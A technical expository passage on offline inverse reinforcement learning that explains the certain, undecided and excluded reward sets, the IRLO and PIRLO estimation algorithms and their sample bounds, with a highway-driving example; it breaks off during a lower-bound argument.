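Lazzati and colleagues had already proved a general version of this result in *Offline Inverse RL*. They showed that the feasible set is not learnable under partial coverage, even if the learner knows the expert's policy in every state, including states the expert never reaches. The missing transitions alone therefore prevent learning.

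Some gaps in coverage are harmless, including those in states that no policy can reach and those at the last step, since nothing follows it. In the example, the data also lack $a_2$ in $s_1$ at step 2, but the learner doesn't need to know where that action leads.

Some ambiguity remains even when the learner knows all the transitions, for a similar reason. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that if two rewards in one environment lead to the same expert policy, the expert's data have the same distribution under both, so no estimator can tell them apart. Lazzati and colleagues instead hold the reward fixed and compare two environments.

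### Certain, undecided and excluded rewards

Although the learner cannot find the feasible set itself, it can still reach a verdict on many rewards. Let $\mathcal P_b$ be the set of all transition models that agree with the true one on every state-action pair in the behaviour policy's support. These are the models that unlimited data would leave open. Write $\mathcal R_{p'}$ for the rewards that would be feasible if $p'$ were the true model. Lazzati and colleagues define the *sub-feasible set* and the *super-feasible set* as

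$$\mathcal R^{\cap}=\bigcap_{p'\in\mathcal P_b}\mathcal R_{p'},\qquad\qquad \mathcal R^{\cup}=\bigcup_{p'\in\mathcal P_b}\mathcal R_{p'}.$$

A reward belongs to the sub-feasible set if it makes the expert optimal under every model in $\mathcal P_b$, and to the super-feasible set if it does so under at least one. The true model is one of those in $\mathcal P_b$, so the true feasible set $\mathcal R$ lies between the two:

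$$\mathcal R^{\cap}\subseteq\mathcal R\subseteq\mathcal R^{\cup}.$$

Every reward then falls into one of three groups. A reward in the sub-feasible set is *certain*, because it is feasible whatever the untried actions do. A reward outside the super-feasible set is *excluded*, because no model consistent with the data makes it feasible. The remaining rewards are *undecided*. With full coverage, $\mathcal P_b$ contains only the true model, so both sets equal the feasible set and no reward is undecided.

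A certain reward may not be the expert's true reward. The zero reward, for example, is certain for any dataset because it makes every policy optimal under every model. Certainty removes doubt about the transitions, but the reward remains ambiguous. Calling a reward "undecided" does not mean it has an even chance of being feasible, since the data give no probabilities for the models in $\mathcal P_b$.

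Lazzati and colleagues prove that these are the tightest bounds on the feasible set that anyone can learn from the data. They first show that a learner can estimate both sets to any accuracy from finitely many trajectories. This is possible because the sets depend only on which state-action pairs the behaviour policy visits, where those pairs lead, and what the expert does in the states it reaches, all of which a learner can find from enough data.

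No method can learn tighter bounds than $\mathcal R^{\cap}$ and $\mathcal R^{\cup}$ from the data. Suppose a method certified as feasible a larger set of rewards than $\mathcal R^{\cap}$. At least one of those rewards lies outside $\mathcal R^{\cap}$, so some model in $\mathcal P_b$ makes it infeasible. An environment with that model would produce the same data, so the method would wrongly certify that reward there. For the upper bound, suppose a method ruled out a reward in $\mathcal R^{\cup}$. Some model in $\mathcal P_b$ makes that reward feasible, and in an environment with that model the method would wrongly rule it out.

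"Tightest" here applies to a learner who knows nothing about the environment except what the data show. The set $\mathcal P_b$ includes models in which an untried action leads anywhere. For a driver who never carried on behind a lorry, it includes a model in which carrying on makes the lorry vanish. Someone who knows enough about traffic to rule out such models can use a smaller $\mathcal P_b$. The intersection then cannot shrink and the union cannot grow, so fewer rewards may remain undecided, but the conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions about traffic.

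### Why the definition of feasibility matters

The bounds above use the weaker definition of feasibility, which requires the expert to be optimal only from the usual starting states. Lazzati and colleagues also construct bounds for the older definition, which requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state. They find that the lower bound is then almost useless.

In a state the expert never reaches, the data don't show which action the expert would choose. Under the older definition, a reward that is certain to be feasible must therefore make every action in that state optimal. If the behaviour policy never reaches the state either, the transitions from it are also unknown. Two actions there might lead to the same next state, so they must have the same reward. They might also lead to different next states, so any two states at the next step must have equal value.

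If the behaviour policy misses at least one state at every step, this reasoning applies throughout the run. From the second step on, every certain reward assigns a single value at each step to the expert's actions and to all actions in states the expert never reaches. It assigns no more than that value to other actions in states the expert does reach. Such a reward can penalise departures from the expert's policy, but it cannot make one later state more worth reaching than another. The observed transitions do not change this result.

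Real records easily meet the condition. One driver's 50 runs can show at most 50 of the 80 highway states at any step, so a learner who treated unseen states as unreached would count at least 30 states as unreached at every step. The weaker definition avoids the problem because it does not require any particular action to be optimal in a state the expert never reaches.

### Both sets in the example

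*Offline Inverse RL* gives a test we can use to work out the two sets for the example. A reward is feasible exactly when, in each state the expert reaches, no other action would give a higher total reward than the expert's, assuming optimal actions afterwards. The expert reaches only $s_0$ at step 1 and $s_1$ at step 2.

At step 2, the test requires $r_2(s_1,a_1)\ge r_2(s_1,a_2)$. Transitions play no part in this condition, so it applies to both sets. For step 1, let $w(s)=\max_a r_2(s,a)$ be the most that anyone can collect in state $s$ at step 2. The test requires

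$$r_1(s_0,a_1)+w(s_1)\ \ge\ r_1(s_0,a_2)+\sum_{s'}p'(s'\mid s_0,a_2)\,w(s').$$

The data place no restriction on where $a_2$ leads. It might even lead back to $s_0$, a possibility that neither of the two environments includes. The sum can therefore take any value between the smallest and the largest of $w(s_0)$, $w(s_1)$ and $w(s_2)$. Let $g=r_1(s_0,a_1)-r_1(s_0,a_2)$ be the immediate advantage of the expert's action. Provided the step 2 condition holds, a reward is certain if

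$$g\ \ge\ \max_s w(s)-w(s_1),$$

and it belongs to the super-feasible set if

$$g\ \ge\ \min_s w(s)-w(s_1).$$

The table applies both conditions to three rewards.

| Reward | Advantage $g$ | $g$ needed to be certain | $g$ needed to avoid exclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for the expert's action in every state, −1 for the other | 1 | 0 | 0 | certain |
| 1 in $s_0$ and $s_2$, 0 in $s_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | undecided |
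| 1 for $a_2$ in $s_0$ at step 1, 0 elsewhere | −1 | 0 | 0 | excluded |

The first reward is certain to make the expert optimal because the expert collects 0 and no policy can collect more, whatever the transitions are. Lazzati and colleagues use the same reward to argue that observing the expert's actions is always enough to find at least one reward that makes the expert optimal. The second is the reward from the non-learnability proof, and whether it makes the expert optimal depends on where $a_2$ leads. The third gives 1 for taking $a_2$ at the start and nothing to the expert. Taking $a_2$ can't reduce later reward, wherever it leads, so the expert cannot be optimal.

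The gap between the two thresholds is $\max_s w(s)-\min_s w(s)$, the largest difference the next state can make under the candidate reward. In longer runs, the value of all later rewards replaces $w$, and the gap can be much wider. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the immediate advantage of an action is at most 2, but at the first of the highway's 400 steps, the total of the remaining 399 rewards can differ by up to 798 between next states. Under a reward with a difference that large, an untried action could lead to a state bad enough to outweigh any immediate gain, so the choice at that step cannot exclude the reward.

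### Certain rewards never show a sacrifice

The threshold for certainty, $\max_s w(s)-w(s_1)$, is never negative, because the maximum includes $w(s_1)$ itself. Every certain reward in the example must therefore pay at least as much for $a_1$ in $s_0$ as for $a_2$. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this is true in general when a deterministic expert generated all the data. For every certain reward, every state $s$ that the expert reaches at step $h$ and every action $a$,

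$$r_h\big(s,\pi_h^E(s)\big)\ \ge\ r_h(s,a).$$

The proof compares the expert's action $a^E=\pi_h^E(s)$ with some other action $a$ in the same state. Let $V^*_{h+1}(s')$ be the most that anyone can expect to collect from step $h+1$ onwards, starting in state $s'$. If the reward is feasible under a model $p'$, then

$$r_h(s,a)\ \le\ r_h(s,a^E)+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a^E)\,V^*_{h+1}(s')-\sum_{s'}p'_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_{h+1}(s').$$

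A certain reward must satisfy this for every model in $\mathcal P_b$. The expert never takes $a$ in this state at this step, so in one of those models $a$ always leads to the next state with the highest value. This doesn't change the values, which depend only on later transitions. The last sum then equals the maximum of $V^*_{h+1}$, and the sum before it, an average of the same values, cannot exceed that maximum. Together the two sums contribute zero or less, so $r_h(s,a)\le r_h(s,a^E)$.

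A reward can meet this condition without being certain. The undecided reward in the table is 1 for both actions in $s_0$, but the expert then goes to a state where the reward is 0, while $a_2$ might lead to a state where it is 1. To be certain, the immediate reward for the expert's action would have to be high enough to make up for the best outcome $a_2$ could have.

A reward can be certain and still assign value to later states. For example, a reward of 2 in $s_1$ and 0 everywhere else is certain, since no action could lead anywhere better than $s_1$ and both actions in $s_0$ give the same immediate reward. But under a reward that is certain, the expert never gives up a present gain for a later one. To conclude that such a sacrifice was worthwhile, the learner would have to know that the rejected action doesn't lead to an equal or larger later gain.

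This restriction excludes a very common kind of motive, giving up some reward now for a later goal. In the earlier example, four rewards fitted the driver who moves left to get past a slow lorry when the learner knew that the lorry turns off with probability 0.2. If the learner has only this driver's runs, it can still certify "indifferent", "keeps to a rule" and "enjoys moving left", because under each of them moving left gives at least as much immediate reward as carrying on and leads to a state at least as good as any other. It cannot certify "wants a clear road", the only one of the four that involves such a sacrifice. Under that reward, the driver gives up 0.5 now to gain 1 at the next step, which makes sense only if the lorry turns off no more than half the time.

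### Why this comes close to copying

*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest way to imitate an expert, uses supervised learning on recorded states and actions to train a policy that predicts the expert's action in each state. It requires no knowledge of the environment's dynamics or of any reward (*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, 2026). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, while IRL would be used to find a reward that explains the routes.

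Lazzati and colleagues conclude that expert-only data bring IRL closer to behavioural cloning and give it the same limitations. Under any reward that is certain to be feasible, the expert's action has the highest immediate reward, or ties for the highest, in every state the expert reaches, so every recorded choice could be justified without considering the future. The extreme case is a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, which just restates the expert's policy as a reward.

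The similarity also limits what a certain reward can contribute in a new environment. By definition, such a reward makes the expert optimal under every model in $\mathcal P_b$. If only the untried actions have different effects in the new environment, its transition model is also in $\mathcal P_b$, so the expert's old policy is still optimal under every certain reward. Planning with the reward then cannot improve on copying the expert, at least as measured by that reward. On a road where the lorry turns off with probability 0.9, carrying on would be optimal under the reward "wants a clear road". A reward under which the optimal behaviour changes in this way cannot be certain, because the new road's model is also in $\mathcal P_b$.

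Cloning has another well-known weakness away from the expert's path. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes it as sensitive to distribution shift and compounding errors, especially once the learned policy deviates from the demonstrations. A small mistake can take the learner into a state that the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and may make further mistakes. In principle, a reward could help by indicating what is worth doing in the new state, but certain rewards differ on this. In the example, one certain reward can make $a_1$ the better action in $s_2$ and another can make $a_2$ better, as long as neither makes $s_2$ too attractive. Whoever selects the reward decides between them.

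IRL with expert-only data still differs from cloning, because the expert's own actions may have different effects in the new environment. Suppose that $a_1$ now leads to $s_2$ and $a_2$ to $s_1$. A learner that plans with the certain reward of 2 in $s_1$ and 0 elsewhere switches to $a_2$, while one that clones the expert continues to take $a_1$. This advantage depends on choosing that reward, because the reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others is equally certain, and a learner that plans with it would still take $a_1$.

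In their highway experiment, Lazzati and colleagues included a "behavioural cloning" reward for each driver, with positive values for the actions that driver took. Their algorithm for estimating the two sets certified this reward for all ten drivers, after the researchers removed samples from the pooled runs in which a driver's action led to a state missing from that driver's own runs. They report that the reward would otherwise have failed certification.

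### What data on one more action can change

The remedy is to learn where the other actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the learner knows the next-state distribution of a non-expert action $a$, and it differs from that of the expert's action, then at least one reward function that is certain to be feasible assigns a higher immediate reward to $a$ than to the expert's action.

Suppose the learner in the example finds out that $a_2$ leads to $s_2$. Consider a reward that gives 0 for $a_1$ in $s_0$, 1 for $a_2$ in $s_0$, 2 in $s_1$ and 0 in $s_2$. The expert, who takes $a_1$, collects 0 + 2 = 2, while taking $a_2$ yields 1 + 0 = 1. No unknown transition can change these totals, so the reward is certain. Before the learner knew where $a_2$ leads, the reward was undecided, because $a_2$ could have led to $s_1$ and earned 1 + 2 = 3, which is more than the expert's total.

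Once the learner knows that $a_2$ leads to some state $s'$, the two thresholds merge into the single condition $g\ge w(s')-w(s_1)$, and no reward remains undecided. The next table shows the result for the three earlier rewards and the new one.

| Reward | Expert data only | $a_2$ known to lead to $s_2$ | $a_2$ known to lead to $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for the expert's action, −1 for the other | certain | certain | certain |
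| 1 in $s_0$ and $s_2$, 0 in $s_1$ | undecided | excluded | certain |
| 1 for $a_2$ in $s_0$ at step 1, 0 elsewhere | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| 1 for $a_2$ in $s_0$ at step 1, 2 in $s_1$, 0 elsewhere | undecided | certain | excluded |

The last column shows why the two actions must have different effects. If both lead to $s_1$, the expert gains nothing later by not taking $a_2$, so the expert cannot be optimal under a reward that is higher for $a_2$.

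In general, if the two distributions differ, at least one next state is more likely after the expert's action than after $a$. If the difference in probability is 0.3, a reward function can assign 10 to reaching that state and up to 3 more to $a$ than to the expert's action, and the expert's action is still at least as good. Large penalties for all other departures from the expert's policy ensure that the remaining unknown transitions don't matter. The smaller the difference between the two distributions, the larger the later reward must be to offset the same immediate loss.

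The learner doesn't always need to know the transition probabilities exactly. The new reward in the example is feasible as long as $a_2$ leads to $s_1$ no more than half the time, so the learner only needs to know whether that probability exceeds one half. For the driver behind the lorry, it could find this out from runs by other people who carried on. If the lorry turned off in about 20% of many such runs, the learner could be confident that "wants a clear road" is feasible, and if it turned off in about 90%, the learner could be confident that it is not.

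Additional data helps only with the actions it covers. Runs in which drivers stayed behind a lorry don't show what would have happened if they had moved right. Without data on moving right, no reward function that is certain to be feasible can give that action a higher immediate reward than the driver's own choice.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati et al.) describes another way around the restriction, which needs no new data. The learner can accept rewards under which the expert's worst-case shortfall from the optimum is small. With a tolerance of 0.1, it could accept a reward that assigns 0.1 to $a_2$ in $s_0$ at step 1 and 0 to everything else. The expert may then be suboptimal under the accepted reward. A small tolerance also admits only rewards under which the expert gives up little. In the example, the worst-case shortfall is at least as large as the immediate gain the expert gives up,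 so a tolerance of 0.1 excludes any reward under which that gain exceeds 0.1.

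## Estimating sets that bracket the feasible rewards

The sub-feasible and super-feasible sets depend on the transition probabilities and on where the expert goes, and a learner with finitely many trajectories can only estimate both. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating the sets. IRLO, short for "Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data", treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. PIRLO, its pessimistic version, also allows for errors in those frequencies, so its two sets very probably bracket the true feasible set.

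Both algorithms take a candidate reward and classify it as certain, undecided or excluded. They don't list the rewards in a set, since there are infinitely many.

### From recordings to a verdict

IRLO first records the expert's action in every state that appears at each step of the expert's trajectories. One observation is enough because the theory assumes a deterministic expert. IRLO then counts how often each action in each state led to each next state in the behaviour data, and uses these counts to estimate the transition probabilities. If drivers carried on behind a lorry in 100 runs and the lorry turned off in 20 of them, IRLO estimates the probability that the lorry turns off when a driver carries on behind it as 0.2. We write $\hat p$ for these estimates and $\hat\pi^E$ for the recorded expert actions.

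To test a reward, IRLO has to compare the expert's action with every alternative, under every transition model that agrees with $\hat p$ on the pairs in the behaviour data. There are infinitely many such models, but only two extreme ones matter. In one, every unrecorded action leads to the best possible next state, and in the other, it leads to the worst. *Extended value iteration* finds both by working backwards from the last step. The upper Q-values are

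$$Q_h^{+}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\begin{cases}\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^{+}(s') & \text{if the behaviour data contain }(s,a)\text{ at step }h,\\[2pt] \max_{s'}V_{h+1}^{+}(s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where

$$V_h^{+}(s)=\begin{cases}Q_h^{+}\big(s,\hat\pi_h^E(s)\big) & \text{if the expert's data contain }s\text{ at step }h,\\[2pt] \max_{a}Q_h^{+}(s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

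The lower Q-values $Q^-$ come from the same equations with a minimum over next states instead of a maximum. The equations keep the maximum over actions because a policy that has left the expert's path can still choose its best action, even if the unknown transitions are the worst possible. In states the expert reaches, the equations can safely use the expert's action because the test checks that action separately in each of those states.

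The expert's actions lead only to other states the expert reaches. Once the data contain all of these states, the expert's action has the same Q-value in both calculations. The reward is certainly feasible if that value is at least $Q_h^+(s,a)$ for every action in every state the expert reaches. It is excluded if the value is below $Q_h^-(s,a)$ for any action in any of those states, and otherwise it is undecided.

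For example, under the reward "wants a clear road", moving left gives −0.5 at step 1 and a clear road gives 1 at step 2. Suppose the data contain the 100 runs above but no run in which anyone moved right.

| Action at step 1 | Immediate reward | Lower Q-value | Upper Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left (driver's choice) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carry on (lorry turned off in 20%) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
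| Move right (no data) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The driver's value of 0.5 is above every lower value but below the upper value for moving right, so the reward is undecided. If moving right also carried a penalty of 0.5, its upper value would fall to 0.5 and the reward would be certain.

Each pass adds up $S$ terms for each of the $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action, so its running time is of order $HS^2A$. For the highway table this is 400 × 80 × 80 × 3, or about 7.7 million multiplications per pass, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

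IRLO can also use a single annotated file that gives the expert's action in every recorded state. The learner then works out which states the expert would visit by following the annotated actions from the starting states. The file must therefore contain every state that can follow an expert action, even the improbable ones, so this approach can require more trajectories.

### A distance weighted by coverage

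To say how accurate the two estimated sets are, Lazzati and colleagues use a Hausdorff distance built on a new way of comparing two rewards. Let $M$ be the largest absolute entry in either reward, and let $\mathcal Z_h$ be the state-action pairs that the behaviour policy can reach at step $h$. The distance is

$$D(r,\hat r)=\frac1M\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal Z_h}d_h^{\pi^b}(s,a)\,\big|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)\big|+\max_{(s,a)\notin\mathcal Z_h}\big|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)\big|\Big).$$

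Inside the support, each error is weighted by how often the behaviour policy visits the pair. An error of 0.5 on a pair that appears in one run in a thousand adds only 0.0005. Outside the support, the largest error at each step counts in full. This doesn't require data on those pairs, because the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets already allow them to lead to any state, so the learner has nothing to estimate there.

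A stricter distance, $D_\infty$, takes the largest error at each step over all pairs, visited or not. If $\hat r$ is close to the true reward $r$, a policy that is optimal for $\hat r$ falls short of the best return under $r$ by at most $2M\,D_\infty(r,\hat r)$, from any state. An accurate set contains a reward this close to the true one, but the data don't identify which one.

Both distances sum errors over the whole run, whereas the distance Metelli and colleagues used for their query bounds is the largest single error. Over 400 steps, a distance of 40 is an average error of 0.1 per step.

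### How much data IRLO needs

Suppose that the behaviour policy covers the expert's actions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that both of IRLO's sets are then within distance $\varepsilon$ of their targets, measured by $D$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the behaviour data contain about

$$\frac{H^3Z\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\Big)+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-d_{\min})\big)}$$

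trajectories and the expert's data contain about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-d_{\min}^E)\big)}.$$

These expressions leave out constants and some logarithms. $Z$ is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behaviour policy reaches, which is at most $HSA$. $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states it reaches at any one step. As before, $d_{\min}$ is the behaviour policy's minimum non-zero visitation probability, and $d_{\min}^E$ is the same quantity for the expert policy.

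The first term comes from estimating the transition probabilities. The proof follows the one by Metelli and colleagues for the full feasible set. It adjusts a reward so that its upper or lower Q-values, and therefore whether it belongs to the set, stay the same under $\hat p$. The adjustment changes each entry of the reward by at most $HM$ times the error in the transition probabilities for that state-action pair, and it leaves uncovered entries unchanged.

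A pair that the behaviour policy visits with probability $d$ appears about $nd$ times in $n$ runs, so the error in its frequencies shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nd}$. The distance $D$ multiplies this error by $d$, giving $\sqrt{d/n}$. Rare pairs have the largest errors but contribute the least to the total, so $d_{\min}$ doesn't appear in the first term. Adding up the contributions and solving for $n$ gives $H^3Z/\varepsilon^2$. The bracket is almost the same as in the query bound of Metelli and colleagues. The extra factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ accounts for random variation in how often each pair appears, which an offline learner can't control.

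The second term is the number of trajectories needed to find the support, and it doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The learner needs at least one sample of every pair the behaviour policy can reach, or it will mistake a covered pair for an uncovered one. For a single rare pair with probability 0.01, the earlier formula gives about 298 trajectories at $\delta=0.05$. The second term uses the same formula but replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the numerator with $\ln(4Z/\delta)$, because the learner must find all $Z$ pairs and the proof requires the chances of missing each to sum to at most $\delta/4$. With the highway table's 96,000 combinations and a rarest probability of 0.001, this change raises the number of trajectories from about 2,995 to about 15,800.

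The requirement on the expert's data is only of this second kind. A single visit to a state reveals a deterministic expert's action there, so a more accurate estimate of the sets doesn't require more expert runs. If the expert generated all the data, $Z$ is the number of combinations of state and step that the expert reaches, which is at most $HS$. The bound then doesn't depend on the number of actions, because the learner has no other actions to estimate.

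For the highway table with every combination covered, $\delta=0.05$ and an average error of 0.1 per step, the first term is about 950 billion trajectories before constants, while the ten drivers recorded 500. The theorem gives a sufficient number for the worst case, so a real problem may need far fewer, but it gives no guarantee for a dataset the size of the driving log.

For the stricter distance $D_\infty$, the first term becomes

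$$\frac{H^4\ln(1/\delta)}{d_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\Big).$$

In $D_\infty$, the largest error at a step counts in full, and it usually comes from a rarely visited pair. The bounds for $D$ and $D_\infty$ are equal if the behaviour policy visits every pair equally often. If the rarest of the 240 highway pairs has probability 0.001 instead of 1/240, the bound for $D_\infty$ is about four times the bound for $D$.

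A learner can avoid needing many samples to cover very rare state-action pairs by treating every pair below a chosen visitation probability as unvisited. The number of samples needed then depends on this threshold instead of $d_{\min}$, but more rewards stay undecided because the learner discards some information. The threshold must be low enough to keep every pair the expert visits.

### Why IRLO can certify the wrong reward

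IRLO's two sets are close to the right ones, but one may not lie inside the feasible set and the other may not contain it. Suppose moving right costs 0.5, so that whether "wants a clear road" is feasible depends only on carrying on. The reward is feasible if the lorry turns off at most half the time. If the true probability is 0.52, the reward is infeasible, but there is about a 38% chance that the lorry turns off in 50 or fewer of 100 runs, in which case IRLO wrongly certifies the reward as feasible. If the true probability is 0.48, IRLO wrongly excludes the reward about 31% of the time. At exactly 0.5, the reward is feasible because the two actions tie, but IRLO excludes it nearly half the time, however many runs it has.

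Any error in the estimate misclassifies some rewards. Let a clear road be worth $v$, let moving left cost $c$, and let $q$ be the probability that the lorry turns off. Leaving moving right aside, the driver's choice is optimal at step 1 if

$$c\le(1-q)\,v.$$

If IRLO underestimates $q$, its limit on $c$ is too high when $v$ is positive, so it includes some infeasible rewards. When $v$ is negative, as for a driver who dislikes a clear road but enjoys moving left, the limit is too low, so IRLO excludes some feasible rewards. The estimated set therefore neither contains the true set nor lies inside it.

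These mistakes are consistent with the accuracy guarantee because the misclassified rewards lie near the boundary of the feasible set. When the true probability is 0.52, reducing the penalty for moving left by 0.02 would make the reward feasible. But someone who wants to know whether a particular reward makes the expert optimal can't tell from IRLO's output whether that reward has been misclassified.

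### PIRLO's margin for error

Lazzati and colleagues call the missing property *inclusion monotonicity*. It requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the feasible set contains the lower set and lies inside the upper set. A learner could satisfy this trivially by returning an empty lower set and an upper set of all rewards, so they also require accuracy.

PIRLO makes the same counts as IRLO, but surrounds the estimated probabilities with a *confidence region* $\mathcal C$, a collection of transition models that very probably includes the true one. A model $p'$ belongs to the region only if, for every pair in the behaviour data,

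$$\big\|p'_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat p_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{N}},\qquad \beta=\ln\frac{4Z}{\delta}+(S_{\max}-1)\ln\Big(e+\frac{eN}{S_{\max}-1}\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of times the pair appears at that step. PIRLO uses the counts in the data for $Z$ and $S_{\max}$. Pairs without data can still lead anywhere.

A reward is certain for PIRLO if it is feasible under every model in $\mathcal C$, and excluded if it is feasible under none:

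$$\widehat{\mathcal R}^{\cap}=\bigcap_{p'\in\mathcal C}\mathcal R_{p'},\qquad\qquad\widehat{\mathcal R}^{\cup}=\bigcup_{p'\in\mathcal C}\mathcal R_{p'}.$$

This form of pessimism applies to verdicts, whereas Zhao and colleagues apply pessimism to the reward values themselves.

In the lorry example, the road at step 2 is either clear or still blocked, so $S_{\max}=2$. Suppose the behaviour policy reaches six combinations of state, action and step, and let $\delta=0.05$. The table shows the verdicts on "wants a clear road", again with a penalty of 0.5 for moving right.

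| Runs that carried on | Lorry turned off | PIRLO's range | IRLO | PIRLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0–44% | certain | certain |
| 100 | 48% | 24–72% | certain | undecided |
| 1,000 | 48% | 40–56% | certain | undecided |
| 10,000 | 48% | 45–51% | certain | undecided |
| 100,000 | 48% | 47–49% | certain | certain |

When the frequency is far from 50%, 100 runs are enough for PIRLO to certify the reward. When it is near 50%, PIRLO leaves the reward undecided until the range no longer includes 50%. A reward can be undecided either because nobody took some relevant action or because too few people did, and more data of the same kind can help only in the second case.

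The region also requires the state after an expert action to appear either in the expert's data at the next step or in the behaviour data as a result of that action. Every recorded move to the left led to a clear road, so PIRLO rules out any other result of that move. Without this restriction, a region built from 100 recorded moves to the left would allow a 24% chance of staying stuck, and the driver's worst-case total would fall from 0.5 to 0.26.

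### Why the sets bracket the feasible set

The proof takes one step once the true transition model $p$ is in $\mathcal C$ and the learner has the expert's action right in every state the expert reaches. The feasible set $\mathcal R$ is then one of the sets in the intersection and also one of the sets in the union. An intersection lies inside each of its members and a union contains each of its members, so

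$$\widehat{\mathcal R}^{\cap}\subseteq\mathcal R\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal R}^{\cup}.$$

Most of the proof shows that these two conditions probably hold. Lazzati and colleagues allow a failure probability of $\delta/4$ for each of four events. The first three are that every pair in the behaviour policy's support appears in the data, every state the expert reaches appears in the expert's data, and every transition distribution lies within its margin. The fourth, that no pair appears far less often than expected, matters only for the sample bounds.

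The bracketing therefore doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. Even if PIRLO's sets are far from the tightest ones, a reward it certifies will very probably make the expert exactly optimal.

PIRLO needs enough expert data. If a rare state is missing from the expert's runs, PIRLO doesn't check the expert's choice there and may certify a reward under which that choice is a mistake. Missing data on an action the expert doesn't take is less serious, because PIRLO allows for an unseen action leading to any state and so treats it more cautiously.

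### A test that a computer can run

Checking a reward against every model in $\mathcal C$ is harder than IRLO's test. In IRLO, the Q-value of the expert's action is the same under every model, so only the alternative action's Q-value varies. In PIRLO both Q-values vary, and both may depend on the same uncertain transitions later in the run. Finding the model that is worst for the expert's action relative to the alternative is a bilinear program, in which unknowns are multiplied together. Bilinear programs are hard to solve in general.

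Lazzati and colleagues therefore let the two sides of the comparison use different models. For every state in the expert's data and every alternative action, the relaxed tests are:

- **Certain:** the expert's lowest Q-value over $\mathcal C$ is at least the alternative's highest.
- **Not excluded:** the expert's highest Q-value over $\mathcal C$ is at least the alternative's lowest.

The first test is stricter than the exact one, so it can only shrink the lower set. The second is more lenient, so it can only enlarge the upper set. The two sets therefore still bracket the feasible set.

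Extended value iteration can find each of these extremes separately. To get the highest value for a recorded pair, it moves as much probability as the margin allows to the best next state, taking it from the worst states first. This requires sorting the states by value, which raises the running time to order $HS^2A\log S$.

The relaxation can leave undecided a reward that the exact test would certify. Suppose two actions lead to the same state, and the expert's next action there leads to a state worth 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to a state worth 0. The expert's first action earns 0.1 more than the alternative, so the expert is ahead by 0.1 whatever the probability is, and the exact test certifies the reward. The relaxed test compares the expert's worst total, 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, with the alternative's best total, 0.6, and doesn't certify it.

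### The price of bracketing

PIRLO needs the same amount of expert data as IRLO but has a larger bound for the behaviour data. Let $\kappa$ be the behaviour policy's smallest probability of visiting any pair that the expert visits. The table gives the terms that depend on accuracy, without their common factor $\ln(1/\delta)\,(\ln(1/\delta)+S_{\max})/\varepsilon^2$. Finding the support takes the same amount of data in all four cases.

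| Distance | IRLO | PIRLO |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | $H^3Z$ | $H^3Z+H^6/\kappa$ |
| $D_\infty$ | $H^4/d_{\min}$ | $H^4/d_{\min}+H^6/\kappa$ |

The new term comes from evaluating the expert's path under two models. The difference between the models can change the expert's total by about $H$ times the margin for error at each step, or about $H^2$ times the margin over the whole run. A truly certain reward may need an adjustment of that size at each of the $H$ steps to pass PIRLO's test, so the distance is about $H^3$ times the margin. The margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n\kappa}$ after $n$ runs. Setting the distance to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives $H^6/(\kappa\varepsilon^2)$.

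This increase is modest for short runs, but with the highway's 400 steps and equal visits to all pairs, the new term is $H^2$ = 160,000 times as large as IRLO's. Rare pairs that the expert never visits don't affect $\kappa$, so the term is smaller when the people in the behaviour data often act as the expert does. Lazzati and colleagues also consider a stricter form of the proof, in which the adjusted reward must equal the original wherever there are no data. Their bound then grows with $H^8$.

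### Whether a better algorithm could need less

Lazzati and colleagues left lower bounds for offline IRL to future work, so their results don't show whether IRLO and PIRLO use more data than necessary. They credit Zhao and colleagues with a lower bound for a related target, the reward mapping, but say this bound isn't tight because it doesn't depend on $\delta$.

No lower bound for the two sets seems to have appeared since. In its review of earlier work, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati and colleagues, 2025) places the known lower bound and its matching algorithm in the setting where a learner can query any state and action. Kim and colleagues (2026) outline an offline algorithm and guarantees on recovering rewards and on how the feasible set shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but no lower bound.

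Earlier arguments do settle part of the question. Recall the two environments that differ only in where $a_2$ leads from $s_0$, and suppose the behaviour policy takes $a_2$ there with a small probability $d$. With probability $(1-d)^n$, it never does so in $n$ runs, and the data then have the same distribution in both environments. Under $D_\infty$ the two feasible sets are a fixed distance apart, so for small $\varepsilon$ any method fails in at least one environment with probability at least $(1-d)^n/2$. Keeping this below $\delta$ takes at least

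$$n\ge\frac{\ln\big(1/(2\delta)\big)}{\ln\big(1/(1-d)\big)}$$

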